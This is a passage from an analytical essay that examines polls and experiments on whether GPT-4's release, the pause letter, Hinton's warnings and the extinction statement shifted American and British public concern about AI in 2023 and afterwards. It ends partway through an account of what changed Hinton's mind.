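The Wikipedia figures also suggest that GPT-4's effect on attention did not depend on the letter. Weekly views of the "ChatGPT" article rose by about 790,000 between the week before GPT-4's release and the week of the letter. About 460,000 of that increase came by 25 March, four days before reports of the letter began.

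## Polls: whether concern moved when attention did

A poll can show that an event changed people's minds only if the pollster asked the same question before and after it, and few did so in 2023. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) counted about 28 high-quality surveys from that year, but most surveys on AI capture a single moment, as Our World in Data noted in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026).

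No repeated question has two readings with only one of the four events between them. But some questions were first asked before GPT-4 and others just after the pause letter, and the two groups show very different amounts of change.

### Questions that began before GPT-4

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the largest change. It has asked US adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in the poll of 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, to 52% in the poll of 31 July–6 August 2023 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

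A rise of 14 points is far too large to be sampling error. (Pew's 2026 poll, with 3,488 respondents, has a margin of error of 1.8 points.) The figure was already 37% in November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, so there is no sign of an earlier upward trend. But all four events fall between the December and August polls, as do the new Bing, the White House meeting and the Senate hearing, so the rise could have come from any of them.

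Fading excitement may also explain some of the growth in the "more concerned" group. The "more excited" group shrank from 15% to 10%, and the "equally" group from 46% to 36%. Someone who tried a chatbot and found it disappointing could have moved into the "more concerned" group without becoming any more worried.

Concern rose by a similar amount at all ages. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a rise of 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. If people had become concerned mainly by using chatbots, the rise should have been largest among the young, who probably used them most. News stories seem a more likely source, but they could have been about new products or warnings.

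The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory called this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%, since 12.3 is 178% of 6.9.

The April figure comes from 350 people in seven groups of 50, and each group then saw a different news item. The December round also used seven items. If its groups were the same size, the number of people mentioning AI rose from 24 to 43. The margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points, so the true rise could be between 1 and nearly 10 points.

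This small study is useful because GPT-4 and the pause letter came between its two rounds, while Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came after both. The number of Americans who thought of AI as a cause of extinction had therefore probably risen before those two warnings. The Observatory suggested that media coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, and at least 80% of each April group had heard of the chatbot. The pause letter is also a possible cause, since it came before the April round.

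The polling company YouGov has tracked concern about extinction in Britain for longer, by asking people to choose up to three causes they think most likely to end the human race. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in June 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). The 2022 poll had 1,747 respondents (YouGov, 2022), so the 10-point rise since then is well beyond sampling error.

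AI was the only possible cause of human extinction on the British list to become a more common answer over those 15 months, but people were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. The interval again includes all four events, and the June poll came soon after the extinction statement, when it was still in the news.

A fourth comparison, in Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), uses polls from 2021 and 2023. Americans had become significantly warier of AI's effect on everyday life, but they reported no more knowledge of AI or daily contact with it than before. This counts slightly against the idea that people became concerned through their own experience of the new systems.

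### Worry about extinction in January 2023

Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 American adults by telephone between 26 and 30 January, shortly before the four events. It asked how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A quarter were very worried and another 30% somewhat worried, a total of 55%, up from 44% in April 2015.

A majority of Americans already expressed some worry about extinction six weeks before GPT-4 and two months before the pause letter. Nobody can tell when in the preceding eight years that worry rose. ChatGPT may have contributed, since it had been available for two months and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it, but so may much else that had happened since 2015.

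The share of people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments had roughly tripled since 2015, from 12% to 35%. But those people were about as worried as people who had heard only a little or nothing, so attention and concern did not go together, at least when comparing different people at the same time.

### What YouGov's American question cannot separate

On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%.

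No American poll with the same wording seems to exist from before YouGov's 3 April reading of 46%. By then, GPT-4 had been out for 20 days and the pause letter had been in the news for five, so the YouGov series can't separate their effects. If the true figure in February had been 35%, for example, either GPT-4 or the letter could have added all 11 points, or each could have added some.

Separating GPT-4's effect on concern from the letter's would require poll results from the two weeks between them, and none of the repeated questions has any. YouGov has two longer American series, on automation at work and on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but it updates them only twice a year, so the whole spring could easily fall between two polls.

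Another possible flaw in the 3 April question is that it came straight after one about the pause letter, which quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". After some criticism, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It moved the pause question later, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction as well, and let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which one in ten did. Still, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as before. A sample of 1,000 could hide a difference of about three points, but the order of the questions can't have mattered much more than that.

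The share of people concerned about extinction was 55% in Monmouth's January poll and 46% in YouGov's first poll, in April. Most of the gap comes from how the polls treated undecided people. In YouGov's poll 13% were unsure, whereas Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, and almost nobody did. Among YouGov's respondents who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned. On this comparison, worry about extinction was no higher just after GPT-4 and the pause letter than in January.

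However, that conclusion is fragile because the two polls had opposite age patterns, so their similar totals could easily be a coincidence. In Monmouth's poll, the oldest group was the most worried (61% of people aged 55 and over, against 46% of those under 35). In YouGov's second April poll, the youngest group was the most worried (60% of people under 30, against 30% of those aged 65 and over).

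### April to November

On 20 November, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. That was three points lower than in April, although Hinton's departure and the extinction statement had both happened in between.

The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two percentages is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sample sizes. Here it is

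√[0.46 × 0.54/20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,989] ≈ 1.16 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 2.3 points, so the fall would be between 0.7 and 5.3 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller November sample.

This margin is too narrow because it ignores weighting. YouGov counts some respondents more heavily than others so that its sample resembles the population, which makes the result depend more on fewer people. If the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of *s*, the margin grows by a factor of about √(1 + *s*²). In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll from early June, *s* was 0.627, which widens the margin by 18%. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), it was 0.809, which widens the margin by 29%. With weights like these, the margin on the change from April to November is 2.7 to 2.9 points, so the three-point fall only just exceeds it.

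Each total is the sum of two rounded percentages, so the actual difference between the samples could be from one to five points. The formula also assumes a random sample, but YouGov recruits people who volunteer for its panel. Concern may therefore not have fallen. But even if the fall between the samples was only one point and the margin was 2.9, concern could have risen by at most about two points.

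The share who were not at all concerned changed more clearly, rising from 17% to 23%. Some people may have heard the warnings and found them unconvincing, or the mention of "profound risks" in April may have made people reluctant to choose that answer.

The November poll came nearly six months after the extinction statement, so it would have missed a short burst of alarm in May or June. Detecting one requires a poll taken much closer to the statement.

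### Before and after the warnings of May

The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the best-timed polls. It surveyed 2,444 American adults about AI in April, before Hinton's announcement (Rethink Priorities, 2023, gives both the 14th and the 21st as the date). It surveyed another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, three days after the extinction statement came out.

Both times, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. It preferred this to YouGov's question because "concerned" is ambiguous. A person who is concerned about extinction might think it likely, think it would be terrible if it happened, or actually feel anxious.

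| Worry in daily life | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| More than that | 8% | 8% |

To express the change as a single number, Rethink Priorities used the *probability of superiority*. Imagine picking one American at random in April and another in June. The probability of superiority is the chance that the June person is more worried, plus half the chance that the two are equally worried:

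P(June > April) + ½ P(June = April)

Based on the rounded shares in the table, the June respondent is more worried in 36% of pairs, the April respondent is more worried in 32%, and the two are equally worried in 32%. Adding half of the ties to 36% gives 52%, which is also Rethink Priorities' own estimate. The figure would be 50% if nothing had changed.

So guessing that the person from June is the more worried of the two would be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Given the sampling error, concern may not have changed, or may even have fallen very slightly. On Pew's question, the same measure gives about 58% for the rise between December and August, with "equally" as the middle answer.

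The comparison between these two surveys is the best evidence that the May warnings did little to increase concern. Hinton's departure, the White House meeting, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement all came between them. Newspapers had put the statement on their front pages in the week of the second survey, so even a brief effect should have been visible on 2 June.

Daily worry is a demanding test, though, because someone could have come to believe that AI might end humanity without worrying about it every day. Rethink Priorities asked about the likelihood of extinction in both surveys, but it changed the question. In April, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. In June, respondents gave a percentage chance by 2100, and the median was 15%, the mean 26% and the most common answer about 1%. These figures don't show whether people came to think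 extinction was more or less likely.

Support for a pause in AI development barely changed either. In April, 57% of respondents were in favour when YouGov used its plainest wording, which gave no arguments for or against. From 1 to 5 June, 56% of 2,000 adult citizens were in favour when asked the same question. But only about a third of the April sample was asked that version, so the comparison could have missed a change of six or seven points.

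In the same June poll, 55% agreed with the extinction statement itself and 18% disagreed. Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed. This agreement doesn't mean that reading the statement, or hearing who had signed it, had changed anyone's opinion.

### When concern probably rose

The table puts the repeated questions in order of their first reading.

| Question | Before | After | Main events in between |
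|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain: AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (June 2023) | ChatGPT and all four events |
| Existential Risk Observatory: AI mentioned without prompting | 6.9% (December 2022) | 12.3% (April 2023) | GPT-4 and the pause letter |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (July–August 2023) | All four events |
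| YouGov, US: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (3 April 2023) | 43% (20 November 2023) | Hinton's departure and the extinction statement |
| YouGov, US: support for a six-month pause | 57% (7–11 April 2023) | 56% (1–5 June 2023) | Hinton's departure and the extinction statement |
| Rethink Priorities: at least a fair amount of daily worry | 29% (April 2023) | 32% (2–3 June 2023) | Hinton's departure and the extinction statement |

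Concern rose on every question first asked before GPT-4, but barely rose on those first asked in April. The simplest explanation is that most of the rise came between December and mid-April, before Hinton spoke, while millions of people were trying chatbots and headlines about AI were multiplying.

This suggests, though not decisively, that new AI systems were the main cause. The pause letter falls inside the same period, and the Observatory's April survey came after it. The questions also measure different things. Pew's respondents weighed concern against excitement, and that balance could have shifted in May without any effect on daily worry. Some of Pew's increase could also date from June or July, after Rethink Priorities' second survey. Most of this uncertainty would disappear if Pew had also asked its question in mid-April.

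The timing is also hard to reconcile with a cascade of alarm that was still growing in May. If GPT-4 or the pause letter had started one, Hinton's warning and the extinction statement should have reached an unusually receptive public and raised concern further, but concern levelled off. The polls can't rule out a cascade that had ended by mid-April, because none of them measured concern week by week before then.

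### Why a single poll in May shows no change

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* gives the sample as 4,415 adults and the date as 16 May, fifteen days after Hinton's announcement.

This is 15 points higher than YouGov's 46% from April, but the rise doesn't show that Hinton alarmed more people, because the two polls asked different questions. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a claim, and people tend to agree with claims put to them in surveys. Their claim was also about a threat to civilisation, a milder prospect than the end of the human race, which YouGov asked about.

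Combining polls that asked different questions can produce almost any trend. Differences in wording probably explain most of the movement between Monmouth's 55% in January, YouGov's 46% in April, the 61% in May and YouGov's 43% in November. Treated as a single series, these figures would suggest that concern fell after GPT-4 and the pause letter, rose sharply after Hinton's departure and then fell sharply.

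YouGov's second April poll shows how much wording can matter even within one questionnaire. While 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. This is illogical, since nuclear war is only one of the ways humanity could end, but naming a specific danger makes it easier to imagine. AI ranked fifth of the nine dangers, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

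Other wordings make AI look like a minor worry. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, only 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. None of these figures is the true level of concern, and none shows whether an event changed it. Measuring a change would require an April poll with the same wording as the one that found 61%.

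### Concern since 2023

YouGov has continued to ask Americans about AI ending the human race, and Pew has repeated its question about concern and excitement over AI, but the two sets of results have not moved together.

| Date | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | | 38% |
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| July–August 2023 | | 52% |
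| November 2023 | 43% | |
| August 2024 | | 51% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 50% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | |
| June 2026 | | 52% |

Concern about extinction had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, in a poll of 1,110 adults reported by the marketing publication MarketingProfs. The ten-point drop since April 2023 is well outside the margin of error, even with a generous allowance for weighting. AI companies kept releasing more capable models during that time, so better models do not automatically make people more afraid of extinction.

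Pew's figure, by contrast, hardly moved. People seem to have become more uneasy about AI in daily life in the first half of 2023 and stayed that way, while their fear that AI might kill everyone partly faded. This would roughly fit if the unease came from something people kept encountering, such as the products themselves, and the fear of extinction came from warnings that had left the front pages. The fear may also have faded because people got used to an idea that had shocked them at first.

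YouGov's figure was 36% before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and 37% in March, despite the burst of attention in between. With samples of about 1,100, the polls could have missed a real rise of five points, but not a change on the scale of the media coverage.

The next change was larger, with concern about extinction rising from 37% in March to 43% by the end of June (YouGov, 2025). The rise is only slightly greater than its likely margin of error, but the 45% recorded in spring 2026 suggests that it was real.

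It has no obvious trigger. Several other answers became more negative by similar amounts between March and June. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%, and about a loss of face-to-face contact from 41% to 46%. Half of respondents now distrusted AI to give accurate information, up from 43%. A prominent warning about extinction would not normally make people worry more about losing face-to-face contact, so these results fit better with people becoming more negative about AI in general. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society had already risen from 34% in December to 40% in March, and it reached 47% in June.

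Fear of unemployment doesn't explain the rise in 2025 either. The share of employed Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, and the share worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35%.

Jobs may matter more for young adults. In Pew's polls, concern among people under 30 slipped to 39% in 2024, then rose to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47% between 2024 and 2026. Over the same two years, the share of young adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States rose from 61% to 73%. The steady rise in young adults' concern looks more like a response to changing circumstances than to any one release or warning.

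YouGov's latest result, from 31 March to 2 April 2026, does not differ significantly from its first, about three years earlier. Few people treat the danger as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

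## Experiments on what a warning does to opinion

A change in opinion between an April poll and a June poll could have many causes, because a great deal happened in between. An experiment avoids this problem by dividing one sample at random on the same day. Suppose a pollster shows a warning to half of 2,000 people and nothing to the other half. Both halves have lived through the same events, and about the same number of people in each have tried ChatGPT or read about GPT-4. Any difference between their answers must come from the warning or from chance, and the likely size of a chance difference is easy to calculate.

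To isolate the effect of an endorsement, researchers must also give both groups the same claim and change only the name attached to it. Otherwise the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning's source from the effect of its content.

### YouGov's three wordings

In its second April poll, while the pause letter was still in the news, YouGov randomly gave each of the 1,000 respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development".

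| What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pause | 57% | 22% |
| The letter, its 1,000-plus technology leaders and their fears of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, plus critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened useful research | 60% | 20% |

Mentioning the letter seems to add four points. If the three groups were equal, each had about 333 people, and the standard error of the difference is

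√[0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333] ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points before accounting for weighting, so the letter's true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 11.5. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect. With 333 in each group, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 11 points or more.

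The experiment is also a weak test of the letter's influence. Wide reporting on the letter had begun nine days before the poll, so many people who got the plain question already knew about it, and for many who got the other wordings, the mention was only a reminder. None of the wordings named Musk or Bengio. The signatories and their fears also appeared in the same sentence, so even a clear effect would not have shown whether it came from who signed or from what they feared.

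In YouGov's first poll, on 3 April, 69% supported the original wording, eight points more than a few days later. Sampling error would not normally produce so large a drop. The letter's influence may have been fading, but support may also have been higher in the first poll because it had just asked people whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The drop was twice as large as the difference between wordings, but much harder to interpret.

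### Reading a news item and answering twice

The Existential Risk Observatory's April survey also tested the effect of actual news items. Each of seven groups of 50 people saw a different item. Before and after, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Rise in average extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0 to 10 scale) |
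|---|---|---|
| Time: the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls for shutting AI development down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN: Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus on the need for a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist: how to stop AI going rogue | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video: the White House responds to concerns about AI | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time: why uncontrollable AI looks more likely | about 4 | 1.3 |
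| Fox News article: the AI "godfather" on AI possibly wiping out humanity | about 4 | 0.9 |

Every item raised both averages. The article about Hinton, the "godfather", did worse than most, although he was probably the most distinguished scientist on the list. This is poor evidence that Hinton was unpersuasive, because the article came from Fox News, and only 55% of its readers expressed any trust in that outlet. More than 80% of readers in each of the other groups trusted theirs, which were CNN, CNBC, Time and The Economist. The experiment also varied the speaker, the argument and the length at the same time as the outlet.

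Groups of 50 are also small. If individual changes in the extinction estimate had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for a scale from 0 to 100, the margin of error on the difference between two items would be nearly 8 points. Chance alone could therefore explain why the items in the table range from 4 to 11 points.

A more basic problem is that there was no control group that answered the questions twice without reading about AI risk in between. People who answer a question, read an alarming article and then see the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. Others may think harder about the question the second time.

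AI Impacts informally surveyed about 570 people for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments and then estimated it again. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. People's ratings of an argument for AI risk are therefore a bad guide to whether it changed their minds.

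The genuine arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points in the main round. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. In an earlier round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. The rounds were not a randomised comparison, but they suggest that a warning is much less persuasive when people hear the reply along with it, as readers of the pause letter's coverage often did.

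Longer reading may change opinion more. In early 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society clearly less favorably. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinion had shifted as if it had not. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on AI replacing workers hardly changed, and the result on humans losing control of AI was inconclusive.

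The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, always in the same order, and the later questions may simply have prompted gloomier answers. The question about society was the same both times. But the researchers included the Doomsday packet to check that opinions could change in one session, and they compared its readers only with their own earlier answers.

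### Headlines with a control group

The best experiments on extinction warnings are the three in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), run between February and June 2024. They included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

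The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four could be expected to appear significant by chance.

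The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of the pause letter had argued, and found no consistent sign that it does. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 in the first study and by a non-significant 0.12 in the third. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the third study.

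This is good evidence that warnings can change opinion, mostly about the danger they describe. It is weaker evidence about 2023, because by 2024 the control group had lived through more than a year of such headlines, and the experiment measured the effect of adding five more. Anyone Hinton had already convinced in May 2023 could have been in either group. The capability question was also ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers mixed how likely a catastrophe was with how bad it would be.

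It may also be hard to get people to act on the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18. In each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message in last place may still persuade people.

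Trippenbach and colleagues also noted that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. This fits their view that prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public, although the low scores may partly reflect the scale of the chart.

A study led by Tabi Ward, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, points to a possible reason. In the study, 1,794 people in three countries each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. The extinction statement compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't tell a story or describe a victim.

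### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment seems to have given people the same extinction warning while varying whether it was attributed to a scientist, an executive or a politician. The closest one is about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive message, a negative message or none, and attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

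| Message | Effect when it came from a scientist | Effect when it came from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative: AI consumes huge amounts of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message made a difference of about 50 points, compared with at most two for changing the messenger. The messenger mattered for only one of the many other outcomes, which ranged from support for regulation to plans for using AI. That one was people's preference for an AI-enabled refrigerator, and with so many outcomes, one such result is about what chance would produce.

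If warnings about extinction work the same way, Hinton's name mattered mainly because it led editors to cover his argument, and readers then responded to the argument rather than to his name. That would also fit what happened in 2023, when famous names clearly drew coverage but concern barely moved after the start of May.

The environmental experiment can't establish this, though. Its journalists were reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger was famous or warning against their own life's work. Expertise should also count for more when the claim is about extinction from AI, which most people can't check, than when it is about a data centre's electricity use, which readers can easily picture.

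An expert's view can even reduce concern. In the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion did worse at raising estimates of the risk than any other argument, including one about music. This was probably because the argument put the experts' estimate at around 5%, as a reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* noticed. Participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so most of them learned that experts were less worried than they were. The extinction statement gave no number, which may have made it more alarming than a survey of its signatories would have been.

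*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments that tested an endorsement of AI rather than a warning. Telling people that scientists agreed about AI increased support for research on it. The effect was indirect. The message made people perceive more agreement, which was associated with more hope and more favourable beliefs. A statement with hundreds of names might similarly make people perceive a consensus about danger, but LeCun and other prominent dissenters would have weakened that impression.

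According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. This view could lead people to discount a warning from an AI scientist, or to find it more believable because it confirms what they already suspected.

Polls that test quotations from well-known people don't settle whether the speaker affects agreement. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters agreed most with a statement from Pope Leo and least with one from the investor Marc Andreessen. But the two statements were completely different, and few people would oppose the Pope's request that AI developers "cultivate moral discernment", whoever made it.

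### Showing people what AI can do

Experiments on capability releases are even rarer. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) showed news of AI advances to members of a national American panel, but they studied trust in AI, and someone can trust a system to work while fearing its consequences.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of using AI. In one German experiment, 862 people read an article about AI, and in another, 868 people chatted with a chatbot. Both experiments varied whether the text stressed risk or progress. Stressing progress increased trust among the readers, and it increased trust indirectly among the chatbot users by reducing their fear. But each person took part in only one experiment and was not randomly assigned to it,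 so the results can't show whether using a chatbot is more alarming than reading about one.

A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups. One would see a new model solve problems that its predecessor failed, one would read a warning from a famous scientist, one would get both, and one would get neither. Comparing the groups would show whether the demonstration or the warning had the larger effect on opinion, and whether a demonstration makes a warning more persuasive, as GPT-4 may have done for the pause letter. It is probably too late to recreate the conditions of spring 2023, because few people in 2026 would be as surprised by a chatbot as people were then.

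Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can't replace such an experiment, because a correlation between use and concern doesn't show that using the products made people afraid. In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also found that experience with tools like ChatGPT was associated with people's concerns about AI, but its survey can't show what caused the association either.

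Age probably explains some of YouGov's gap, since younger adults were much more concerned and presumably used AI more. It could explain all 26 points only if nearly all frequent users were young and nearly all non-users were old. People who follow technology news are also more likely to try a chatbot and to hear the warnings, and some may have tried one because a warning made them curious.

Non-users were about as concerned as frequent users about nuclear weapons (69% and 70%), though less concerned about some of the other dangers on the list. So general anxiety doesn't fully explain the gap in concern about AI. The gap has something to do with AI itself, but it could come from using the systems, reading about them, or both.

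### From one reading to a whole spring

The experiments show that warnings can raise concern, which is consistent with the national polls barely moving after the warnings of May. Suppose a warning worries an extra 8% of its readers, a quarter of adults read it, and the effect lasts until the next poll. The national figure would rise by two points, too little for the April and June polls to detect reliably. If half the effect wore off before the next poll, the rise would be one point.

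By the same arithmetic, one warning is unlikely to explain the 14-point rise that Pew recorded between December and August. Even if every adult in the country had read and remembered this hypothetical warning, the rise would have been eight points. Several warnings together might have had a larger effect, or people might have passed their alarm on to others.

Experiments like these can't detect alarm that passes between people, because participants read alone and answer within minutes, without seeing a colleague sign a letter or hearing a friend worry. The experiments measure only a warning's direct effect, and the size of that effect can't be used to infer how far alarm would spread.

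These experiments also don't show what repeated warnings do. The tenth story about extinction might add almost nothing because readers already understand the point, or it might persuade people who had dismissed the first nine as a fad. Hou and colleagues left open the possibility that continued exposure has larger effects, and the Existential Risk Observatory called for studies that follow people over time. A researcher could send a random half of a panel one warning a week for three months, then survey both halves a month after the last one. If the gap between the halves had grown with each warning and lasted through that final month, this would be much stronger evidence that repeated warnings cause lasting concern than an experiment with a single reading can provide.

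## Whether GPT-4 prompted the warnings, and whether one warning prompted the next

The effects of new models and of warnings are hard to separate in spring 2023, because the scientists who gave the warnings had been trying the new models themselves. An experiment can separate them by showing a new model to one group and a warning to another. If GPT-4 was the reason the scientists spoke out, their warnings were one effect of its release, so the release and the warnings are not competing explanations.

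The table sets out three possible causal diagrams. An arrow means "helped to cause".

| | Diagram | If OpenAI had not released GPT-4 | If nobody had written the pause letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Release → public | Much less attention | Little difference |
| Through experts | Release → experts → public | The experts stay quiet or speak later | Hinton and the extinction statement's signatories speak anyway |
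| Chain of warnings | Warning → next warning, with each warning → public | The warnings may still come, once somebody goes first | Later warnings become less likely |

All three could be partly true. To tell the second from the third, we need to know why the experts spoke when they did, and most of the evidence is their own testimony. That testimony deserves some caution because they gave much of it weeks or months later, and a scientist who spoke up because others had would probably still remember being moved by the evidence.

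### What the pause letter owed to GPT-4

The pause letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, so without that model it would have needed a different central demand. But its broader complaint was about an "out-of-control race" over "recent months", which also covers ChatGPT, Bing and Bard.

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute used GPT-4 as evidence of how far AI had come, but it took its reasons for concern from books and papers that predate the model. The letter's first footnote lists 12 works on the risks of AI, and all but one, a paper on the labour market, date from 2022 or earlier.

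The institute had also organised an open letter in 2015. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a closed-door meeting that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, hosted in Puerto Rico at the start of that year. The meeting led to the letter, in which many prominent researchers called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". By 2023 the institute wanted a halt. To explain the urgency, its new letter quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review might become important "at some point" before training future systems, and added, "That point is now."

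GPT-4 therefore probably determined the letter's threshold and much of its timing, but it can't have been the source of the institute's concern. The timing is a little uncertain because the institute may already have been planning something. The letter is dated only eight days after GPT-4's launch, which is quick for a text that several experts contributed to.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) presents the views of early signatories interviewed for a course at MIT. Many had signed for reasons other than certainty that AI threatened human existence, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many experts GPT-4 had persuaded of that danger.

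### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton explained his change of mind several times in the weeks after he left Google, and GPT-4 plays a small part in what he said. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he named three "ingredients":

- PaLM, a Google language model that he had used "a year or two ago", could explain why a joke was funny. He had long treated this as a test of whether such systems understood anything.
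- Chatbots like ChatGPT knew thousands of times more than any person, with about a trillion connections against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain. He took this to mean that they had a better way of learning.
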